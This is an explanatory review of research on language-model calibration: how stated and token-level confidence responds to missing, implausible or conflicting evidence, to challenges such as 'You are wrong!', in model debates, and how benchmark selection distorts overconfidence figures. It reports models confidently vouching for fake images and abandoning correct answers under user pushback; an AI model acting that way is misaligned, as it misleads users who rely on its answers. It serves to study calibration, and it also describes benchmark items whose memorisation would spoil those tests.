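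The high probabilities in version 3 are consistent with the low confidence in version 4, because a model may correctly lower its confidence when the paper is missing and still give too much credit to a paper with a serious flaw. Version 4 removes the paper, which is an obvious change, and then measures the model's confidence in its own answer. In version 3 the paper is present, and the model has to judge how much a flaw should count against it.

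Newer models did not do clearly better on the calibration items. In BGPT's earlier panel of 15 models, 13 had a Brier score below 0.25, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.149. Claude Opus 5.5's skill score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.18, although 12 of its 74 answers were unreadable and did not count. With so few items, the difference may be due to chance, but calibration shows no sign of the large improvement seen in accuracy on other tests over the same period.

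### Missing evidence and token probabilities

The REFUTE pilot measured stated confidence. In July 2026, Dixon instead tested token probabilities, using two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The test used artificial cases with three possible states, where the correct probabilities are known exactly. Dixon adjusted the models' token probabilities with a formula fitted on separate cases, then compared them with the correct ones.

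The study measured error as the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they match. On ordinary cases, the average error was about 0.04 for both models. In a 24-scenario experiment, leaving out evidence raised the error by 0.17 for one model and 0.20 for the other, so the models had been using the evidence. But the error would also rise if a model gave an equally high probability to a different answer, so this result alone does not show that confidence fell appropriately.

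Removing the prior (how common each state is) had no clear effect on average. Tversky's students made too little use of base rates, but 24 scenarios are too few to conclude that the models did the same.

Dixon also found that the order of the prompt mattered more than its wording. When Dixon reworded the prompt, one model's probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 94% of trials and the other's in 100%. When Dixon moved the evidence from after the definitions of the states to before them, these rates fell to 71% and 81%.

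The adjustment raised the correlation between the spread of the token probabilities and how uncertain the evidence left the case from about zero to 0.74. A researcher looking only at the raw probabilities would have concluded that these models could not tell weak evidence from strong evidence, even though the probabilities contained much of the information needed to do so.

### Recent news

Evidence about a new event is scarce without anyone editing it out, because hardly any reliable sources cover the event at first. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives the results of asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers scored the answers by hand. Many were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current.

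According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article about the report, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

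These errors involve shifted evidence as much as weak evidence. Years of text describe Starmer as prime minister or a candidate for the job, but only a few weeks of text describe Burnham in that role. A model that relies on its training data can therefore have plenty of evidence for an answer that is no longer true. The football answers, like DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday, were visibly inconsistent only when the questions were repeated.

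A separate trial by Full Fact, published in August 2026, tested conditions closer to breaking news. From February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing fact checks of them, then asked again afterwards. In effect, they asked each question without and then with a key piece of evidence. The first five months produced 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model said that a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real, but all three corrected themselves once the fact check was online. In other cases the new evidence made no difference. For example, two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was genuine.

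Full Fact did not state how many questions it asked in total, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also did not measure confidence. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that the current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. If a model could not open a link, it had even less evidence than Full Fact intended, and it should have said that it could not see the picture instead of vouching for it.

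Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that models also rarely admitted not knowing an answer in a 2026 Open Data Institute test, which used more than 22,000 prompts about British public services. Most of the models named in the article were small or already old. In May, the start-up Forum AI tested four major chatbots on news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes its finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding depends on how well that model recognised errors in polished answers.

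### Do the older findings still apply?

In the REFUTE pilot, average confidence across 25 current models fell by almost two thirds when evidence was withheld. It is therefore no longer true in general that models' confidence hardly changes without evidence. That claim came largely from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as those in RefusalBench, which reported the highest possible confidence for most of their responses. The REFUTE pilot is small, but its faults concern how easily models could guess the answers and don't explain why confidence fell so far.

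However, missing evidence is easiest to notice when an entire paper is removed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, stayed far too confident when Li, Shung and Stadie withheld only the paragraph that contained the answer. It is still unclear whether much larger models avoid this error. The REFUTE items with hidden numbers would be a good test, because they keep the packet but leave out important information. Accuracy on these items was 84%, so a calibrated model's confidence should have fallen from 98% to about 84%. BGPT's summary does not report confidence for that condition.

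The older findings about abstention are harder to update because the pilot made models choose an option. On AA-Omniscience, where models are free to decline, current models' hallucination rates differ enormously. AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training suppresses abstention may therefore still hold for some developers' models but not others. Repeating its comparison would require versions of a current model from before and after that training, and the leading developers do not usually release both.

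## What happens to confidence when the evidence is false, implausible or in conflict?

Plentiful evidence can still deserve little trust. As with the fact-checker's claims, the confidence it warrants depends on the base rate. If a treatment started at even odds of working, a trial report that multiplies those odds by nine warrants 90% confidence in it. If the treatment is a household object, and one such object in a thousand works, an equally strong report warrants only about 1%. A second, independent one would raise this only to 7.5%.

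### Trials of bowling balls and poisons

To find out whether language models make this kind of adjustment, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact. It starts from 203 clinical questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a certain treatment than with an alternative. The evidence consists of the randomised trials that experts had considered sufficient to answer it, about two per question. GPT-5-mini then replaced every mention of the treatment with one of four kinds of substitute:

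- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The rest of each trial stayed the same, including the results. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, which left 809 items.

Nine models answered the questions under four prompts. One prompt gave only the question, and the other three added the trials. Of those three, one also told the model to be sceptical, and another told it that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer. The models chose from "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain", or in a separate condition answered in their own words.

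Without the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often, usually because they had no evidence rather than because they noticed that the treatment was absurd. With the trials, they answered much as they did about the real treatments. The clinician prompt made no difference. The sceptical prompt produced more "uncertain" answers, but even with that prompt, replacing the real treatment with an absurd one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Larger models, reasoning models and a model trained on medical text were no more sensitive to the substitution.

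Mo and colleagues also computed the probability of each of the four labels before the model wrote anything. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, spread probability fairly broadly across the labels when given the question alone. Adding the trial evidence concentrated the probability on one label and left almost none on "uncertain", whether the treatment was real, a nonsense word, an object or a poison. Other models showed the same pattern. The models' confidence therefore hardly depended on whether the evidence was believable. It can't be called overconfidence in the strict sense, because nobody has run the trials that would show how often the answers are right.

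Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the models' written reasoning by whether it openly recognised that the treatment was implausible, hinted at a problem or showed no awareness of one. Its labels matched human ones in 90% of a sample of 70. Open recognition was rare without the trials and almost absent with them. More often, a model explained the oddity away. One took a SIM card to be some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material. For everyday objects, reasoning of this kind often appeared in more than 80% of responses without the trials, but far less often with them. For poisons, up to 80% of the responses with trials showed no awareness of a problem.

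A case study of the word "toaster" in Qwen2.5-7B suggests how this happens. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish objects from treatments using the model's internal state, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the edited trials. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. This did not fully happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials. In the edited text, "toaster" does play the part of a treatment, and a good reader would also keep track of that, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model had come to believe toasters are medical treatments.

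### Did the questions ask for a conditional answer?

A typical question in MedCounterFact begins "Given these studies", which a reader could take as a request to report what the studies found, whether or not it is true. On that reading, "higher" is a correct answer to a question about a bowling ball, and the model can be fully confident in it.

This objection holds for the nonsense words. A model that has never seen "blirbex" should assume it is a new drug, so a confident answer based on two trials is reasonable. The same is true for many of the real drugs, since doctors do find new uses for old ones. The prompt also defined "uncertain" in terms of missing, imprecise or very low-certainty evidence, without mentioning implausible treatments.

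The objection is much weaker for the sceptical prompt, which instructed the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence was implausible. An answer that simply assumes the evidence is true ignores that instruction. The objection also doesn't excuse the free-form answers, which Mo and colleagues describe as confident and without caveats. In those, a model could have reported the trials' result and then warned that mustard gas is a poison. The missing warnings are therefore better evidence of a failure than the confident labels are.

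In some tasks, a model ought to repeat false input. A user who wants a table written out as text, for example, doesn't want the model to correct it silently. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into sentences. Its main automatic judge rated the results only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data contradicted the facts, and another judge found a difference three to four times as large. Both differences are small, which is desirable for this task.

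Mo and colleagues don't say how models should respond to every false context, and they agree that models should usually stick to the evidence they receive. But they think a model should sometimes question improbable evidence, as a healthcare provider would. They are unsure where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should lie, but conclude that the nine models they tested had no such boundary. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

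### Conflicting, irrelevant and unreliable passages

*From Evidence to Belief* tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on evidence with more ordinary faults than the bowling-ball trial, and compared the results with Bayesian updating. Under Bayesian updating, confidence in a hypothesis should rise when evidence supports it, fall when evidence counts against it, and stay the same when evidence is irrelevant. The table gives GPT-4o's stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions.

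| Evidence shown | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Original passage plus some negated sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

GPT-4o became more confident with the original passage and less confident with the conflicting one, as it should. The conflicting sentences lowered its confidence by 5 points and its accuracy by 5.5, so its confidence fell by about the right amount, though it was still 20 points too high. But on a set of mathematics problems, false solutions raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

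These averages don't cleanly test Bayesian updating, because the experiment recorded confidence in whichever answer the model gave, and that answer could change between conditions. If a model favors A and is then given an argument for B, its confidence in A should fall. But if it switches to B, it could be confident in B without violating Bayes' rule. A better test would measure the probability the model assigns to A with and without the argument.

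The irrelevant passages raise a similar problem. They lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 6 points, which *From Evidence to Belief* counts as a departure from Bayesian updating. But they also distracted the models. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the science questions fell by 14 points, and so did its confidence. A model that makes more mistakes after reading irrelevant text should be less confident, so the Bayesian rule conflicts with good calibration here. Passages from a completely different field distracted the models less, and the results were closer to those without a passage.

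Adding negated sentences to the original passage barely changed the models' confidence or accuracy. This held even with equal numbers of true and contradictory sentences, provided that enough of the original passage remained. The researchers suggest that the models favoured the sentences that fitted what they had learned in training. If so, the models' high confidence was justified on these questions, but it would not be on questions where they had learned something false.

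A second experiment kept the right answer in the passage and varied the passage's reliability. The more reliable version might cite an authority instead of an anonymous post, give more detail, describe more recent findings, or report a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness account. The models' stated confidence rose with reliability, as Bayesian updating requires. But when the versions differed in source credibility or detail, the models were more accurate and better calibrated with the less reliable version.

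The test's design partly explains this apparent failure. Both versions always contained the right answer, so the anonymous posts were as trustworthy as the authorities, and a model that ignored the source would have done no worse. ECE can show whether a model discounts weak sources properly only if those sources are wrong more often than strong ones, as the memoir in the wedding example is.

### Images that contradict expectations

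With images, models often make the opposite mistake and rely on what they have learned over what the image shows. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built PriVE-Bench from pairs of images, one ordinary and one edited to violate an expectation. A bird might have an unusual number of wings, or a fashion item an altered logo. In the medical pairs, the researchers replaced the tumour region of a brain scan with the same region from a different type of scan, and asked models whether the image was consistent. The evaluation used 1,469 edited images.

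Average accuracy across eight models fell from about 75% on the ordinary images to 38% on the edited ones. In 59% of the answers about edited images, the model described what is usual instead of what the image showed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78% to 47%. Counting was hardest, with 78% of answers giving the usual number. Sun and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence, but less than 10% of each model's answers were ambiguous or noncommittal.

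Difficulty seeing the relevant details explains at most part of these errors. A magnified view of the relevant area raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 12 points, and a cropped view raised GPT-5's by 4.5, but both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open-weight models. Showing the ordinary and edited images together helped seven of the eight models, but none of them came close to its accuracy on ordinary images.

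The main prompts also included a reminder of what is usual before the question, so the results come from a stress test. Models might do better when a user simply asks what is in a picture.

### What decides whether evidence or prior belief wins

Models followed the evidence they were given over common sense in MedCounterFact, but relied on their expectations despite the evidence in PriVE-Bench. A model that always relied on its input, or always on its training, would not produce both results.

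Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula that can describe both outcomes. They first measured how probable a model found each possible answer, then showed it a suggested answer from a user or a tool. For two competing answers,

final odds = (initial odds)^w × pull of the evidence.

A Bayesian reasoner gives its initial belief full weight (w = 1). In arithmetic tests on nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model calculates 4 × 28 + 15 and starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the right answer, 127, over 137. A calculator then returns 137, which shifts the odds towards 137 by a factor of 4. With w = 1, the odds are still 9/4 in favour of 127, a probability of 69%. With w = 0.4, they are 9^0.4 / 4 ≈ 0.6, a probability of 38%, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

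If models give too little weight to their initial beliefs, that would explain why trial reports so easily overrode what they knew about bowling balls. It can't explain the results on PriVE-Bench, where models stuck to their initial beliefs. The evidence there probably had too little effect because it was a single detail of an image that contradicted a strong association. The formula comes from tests with text, so applying it to images is a guess.

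The same experiments show that a model can recognise a bad answer and use it anyway. When Kawada and Kellis asked models only to check a suggested answer, they often correctly rejected it, but they adopted the same suggestion when given it while solving the problem. On one kind of logic problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected. The toaster result fits this pattern, as does an attempted remedy in MedCounterFact. Mo and colleagues had another model flag dangerous or implausible evidence, but the two models they tested still mostly followed the evidence.

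The form of the evidence also matters. In the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a written summary the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. A stated rate of heads could carry the weight of 54 observations under one question, while under another question with the same correct answer, no amount of new evidence moved the answer away from that rate. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier findings that the outcome also depends on how prominent the subject was in the training data and on how the context expresses its claim. A randomised trial described in formal prose that repeatedly names the treatment may therefore influence a model more than the trial's plausibility justifies.

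Models may also have followed the text in both cases. MedCounterFact's false evidence was text, and PriVE-Bench's prompts stated the usual expectation. If models give written statements more weight than images, the two failures have the same cause. Running PriVE-Bench without stating the expectation in the prompts would help test this.

Whether a model should follow the documents or its own knowledge when they conflict depends on how often each is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows why no fixed rule can be best everywhere. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and the documents are right with probability π. Always following them then scores 2π − 1 on average. If the model's own knowledge is right 70% of the time, always relying on it scores 0.4, so following the documents is better only when π exceeds 70%. Following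 them scores 0.9 when π is 95%, but 0 when π is 50%. The prompt seldom indicates how reliable the documents are.

A model also can't determine whether it or a document is right by measuring how strongly they disagree, because the disagreement is just as large when the model is right as when the document is. Pham Van and Tran tested this with questions about Wikidata facts, some with deliberately false context. They used a method called AdaCAD, which gives more weight to the context the more it changes the model's predictions. When the context was false, the average weight was 0.375 on questions Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without context and 0.367 on questions it couldn't. On the questions it could answer without context, adding false context led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with ordinary prompting.

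### "Are you sure?"

A user can also push a model to change its answer without offering any evidence. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" They did this whether or not the answer was right, so the reply carried no information about whether it was. The table shows the number of right answers.

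| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers after the mild question and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to the question but gave up 93 right answers after the flat contradiction. A single tendency to give way can't explain both results, since GPT-5.2 lost more right answers after the milder challenge. The models may have learned different responses to particular phrases. A model can reasonably treat a contradiction as some evidence, because people who object are often right. But such evidence would justify lower confidence or a second check, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up more than 60% of its right answers in this test.

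In a third run, Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to the score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. This scoring rewards exaggeration. A model with probability p of being right can expect x(2p − 1) points for stating confidence x, so it should state 100 whenever p is above 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, 69.0, which Saadat and Nemzer describe as strong calibration, but with its 169 right answers it would have scored the same by stating 100 every time. GPT-5.2 scored 42.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.4, while constant confidence would have given them at most 33 and 31. Those two models must therefore have been more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They were also the two that gave up most of their right answers under pressure.

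### Debates in which both sides grow more confident

A model can also become more confident after hearing opposing arguments. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech the model privately stated its chance of winning. Since exactly one side wins, the average over both sides should be 50%. The actual average was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones.

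In 62% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence that they would win. Prasad and Nguyen overstate the problem when they call this logically impossible. Each model gave its number before reading its opponent's latest speech, and two calibrated debaters with different information can occasionally both expect to win. But only one side can win each debate, so calibrated confidence can't average more than 50% across both sides, and the 83% average does show overconfidence.

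When models then debated identical copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50% to 57%. A prompt that asked the model to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise to 3 points. For comparison, Meer and Van Wesep found in 2007 that US college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

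These results don't depend on who won, so they aren't affected by the AI judges' verdicts, which often differed between judges and were sometimes inconsistent even for a single judge. The opposing side also won about 70% of the time. That could justify high confidence on that side, but only if the other side's confidence were correspondingly low.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both stubbornness and excessive doubt in the same models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3. As in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the models were more confident in an answer when it was their own, but they also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. The first effect fits the debates, where each new speech added to the case the model had already made. The second fits the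 collapse after "You are wrong!", but by itself it would predict falling confidence in the debates as well. The difference may arise because the objection comes from a rival in the debates and from the user in the other case. Giving models the same objection from a rival and from a user would test this.

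## Do challenge sets reveal overconfidence or create it?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only those 100 questions. On this test, the model's confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is 0%, so it looks overconfident by 90 percentage points.

The distortion is smaller if the researcher keeps the questions that a different model got wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the first model will get about 90 of those 100 right and still look calibrated. If the two tend to fail on the same questions and the first gets only 50 right, it will look overconfident by 40 points.

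Bayes' rule shows which kinds of selection are harmless. Let x be everything the model sees, meaning the question and its evidence:

P(right | x, selected) = P(right | x) × P(selected | x, right) / P(selected | x).

If the researcher chooses items using only x, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel, so a model that reports the true P(right | x) stays calibrated on the chosen items. If the researcher keeps only failures, P(selected | x, right) is 0, and even that model looks overconfident.

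A model that is calibrated only on average, such as one that reports 60% confidence with or without the evidence, can still look overconfident on items selected by their input x. This overconfidence is a real fault, because the missing evidence was detectable from the input.

### Trick questions in psychology

Psychologists argued about this problem in the 1990s. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that experimenters had found so much overconfidence because they favoured questions with surprising answers. On their account, people judge which of two cities is larger from cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and they know from experience roughly how often each cue is right. Questions with surprising answers are the ones where the cues mislead, so confidence that is accurate for cities in general is too high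 for the cities in the test.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) found that participants were about 67% confident and 53% correct on a typical set of general-knowledge questions. When asked which of two randomly drawn large German cities had more inhabitants, they were about 71% confident and 72% correct. Juslin (1994) tested the effect of question selection more directly by having some people pick questions that they thought would test knowledge well. Other people were overconfident on the picked questions but hardly at all on questions drawn at random.

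Griffin and Tversky disagreed. They drew pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence, which was greatest when people judged which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. Accuracy on that question was close to chance, but people had vivid impressions of the states to rely on, which fits the idea that the strength of evidence affects confidence more than its weight does. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) also sampled questions at random. They found only slight overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

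The random city questions were also much easier than the general-knowledge questions, so difficulty could have explained the contrast. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed the studies with two-option questions and found that random and picked questions still produced different results after they allowed for difficulty. How the questions were chosen therefore explains part of the overconfidence in the early experiments. The amount of overconfidence that remains depends on the subject and the form of the answer.

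### Noise and the hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that random error in people's judgments can produce such patterns without any bias towards confidence.

For example, suppose a predictor has a 60% chance of being right on half of its questions and an 80% chance on the other half. It reports the correct figure three times out of four and the other figure the rest of the time. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but the same answers give two different pictures:

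| How the researcher sorts the answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 65% | 60% |
| Easy questions | 75% | 80% |
| Answers with 60% confidence | 60% | 65% |
| Answers with 80% confidence | 80% | 75% |

The predictor looks underconfident on the easiest questions when results are sorted by difficulty, but overconfident on its most confident answers when they are sorted by confidence. A test with only hard questions would show 5 points of overconfidence but not the matching underconfidence on easy ones.

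Language models show the hard-easy effect too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with a preregistered analysis plan. Across the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law-school admission test, where accuracy was 59%. On science trivia and on reading questions from a college entrance exam, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

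Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. If S_i is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

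Σ S_i × q_i, summed from i = k − r to k + r.

With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, and their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

Selection can't explain this result. The researchers set the difficulty without looking at anyone's answers, the margin appears in the prompt, and the score compares confidence with the true chance rather than with a single outcome. But the averages combine very different models. The slope in the table shows how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. It is about 0 if confidence follows difficulty fully and about 1 if confidence doesn't respond at all.

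| Models | Confidence | True chance | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

In LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident of guessing someone's age at death to within a year as to within 20 years. The reasoning models were nearly calibrated, and their confidence correlated with the true chance of being right at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Testing models on hard questions therefore doesn't always produce the hard-easy effect. LifeEval doesn't show whether the chat models misjudged the difficulty at random or ignored it, but their confidence was misleading either way.

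Michael and colleagues made their own selections from the other sets, keeping only questions that every model had answered in a readable form. This left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model had hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". This probably makes the models look more confident than they were, though the dropped responses were a small share of the thousands in total.

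### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration results for language models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that kept only questions leading models did badly on. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts submitted questions, and a program put each one to several leading models. An open-ended question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers reduced these to 2,500. The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design.

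At launch, the models' calibration errors ranged from 73 to 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page that has the current ranking, calls errors above 80 combined with accuracy below 10% strong evidence of confabulation. The figures show that models gave confident wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, had an accuracy of 2.7% and an RMS calibration error of 89, which is possible only if its average confidence was between about 76% and 92%.

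A rough calculation shows how much of that the filter could have caused. Suppose a calibrated model could answer 60% of the 57,000 rejected attempts and 2.7% of the 13,000 that passed, and couldn't tell the two groups apart. It would give every question its overall accuracy:

(0.6 × 57,000 + 0.027 × 13,000) / 70,000 ≈ 49%.

The model calibrated on everything the experts submitted would look overconfident by about 47 points on the questions that passed. GPT-4o was overconfident by at least 74 points. Even if the calibrated model had answered every rejected attempt correctly, its average confidence on the questions that passed could not have exceeded 82%. No single model is likely to have come close to answering them all, since one success by any of several models was enough to reject an open question. The 60% is invented, and many attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Still,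 the filter could plausibly account for half or more of GPT-4o's overconfidence, though it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

The table adds newer results. The last two rows come from Scale Labs' November 2026 ranking, and the three rows above them are Scale's May 2026 figures, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the approximate score of a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence.

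| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Most of the fall in calibration error from 89 to 39 comes from higher accuracy. A model that gets more than half of the questions right can't be overconfident by 89 points on average. The leading model's error is 86% of what it would be if the model were always certain, not far below GPT-4o's 91%.

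Comparisons between models with equal accuracy are more informative, because both models faced the same filtered questions. The second-ranked model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got about 46% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 respectively. Weaker models differed too. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. One model in the ranking has an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34, while another has 19.4% and 65. A model can therefore recognise that many of these questions are too hard for it, and the filter didn't force high calibration errors on every model. These comparisons are still imperfect, because the filter penalises a model more if it tends to make the same mistakes as the models used for filtering, and developers of later models have had access to the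 public questions.

The exam can't show how overconfident these models are on the questions people ordinarily ask. Measuring that would require a sample of those questions, or at least the models' confidence on the attempts the filter rejected.

### Filters that keep faulty questions

Selecting questions that a model fails also favors questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys but only 190 of the others, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

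In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions on the exam with teams of experts. They approved 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143, sometimes changing only the explanation that accompanies the answer. They could not settle the other 689. The table shows how the corrections changed two models' results on the text-only questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
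|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all | 33% | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2, corrected question or answer | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all | 39% | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected question or answer | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 |

Faulty items thus accounted for about a fifth of each model's calibration error on the whole exam, and unsettled questions may account for more. Correcting a question's faulty wording raised confidence by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, so the flaws had already lowered confidence a little. The repairs could also have made the models look too good, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspicious items. A wrong answer key that matches those answers is less likely to be noticed than one that contradicts them.

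### Pairs in which exactly one answer is right

Selecting questions can distort calibration even if the selection favours neither success nor failure. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's confidence follows what it knows as training continues. The paper compares checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. A knowledge contrast set contains the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly.

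A contrast set like this is useful because the question stays the same and only the model's knowledge changes. A method that estimates confidence from how hard the question looks must give both checkpoints about the same confidence, so it can't identify which one is right. But the set includes only questions that exactly one checkpoint answers correctly, so accuracy over both checkpoints is always 50%. If each checkpoint has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, 80% is the ideal confidence, yet it looks 30 points too high on the contrast set.

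Wang and colleagues correct for this by asking how likely each answer is to be the right one, given that only one of them is. If the confidences are p₁ and p₂, the corrected value for the first answer is

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

If the two confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives 0.73 and 0.27. By the same calculation, two confidences of 0.8 become 0.5 each.

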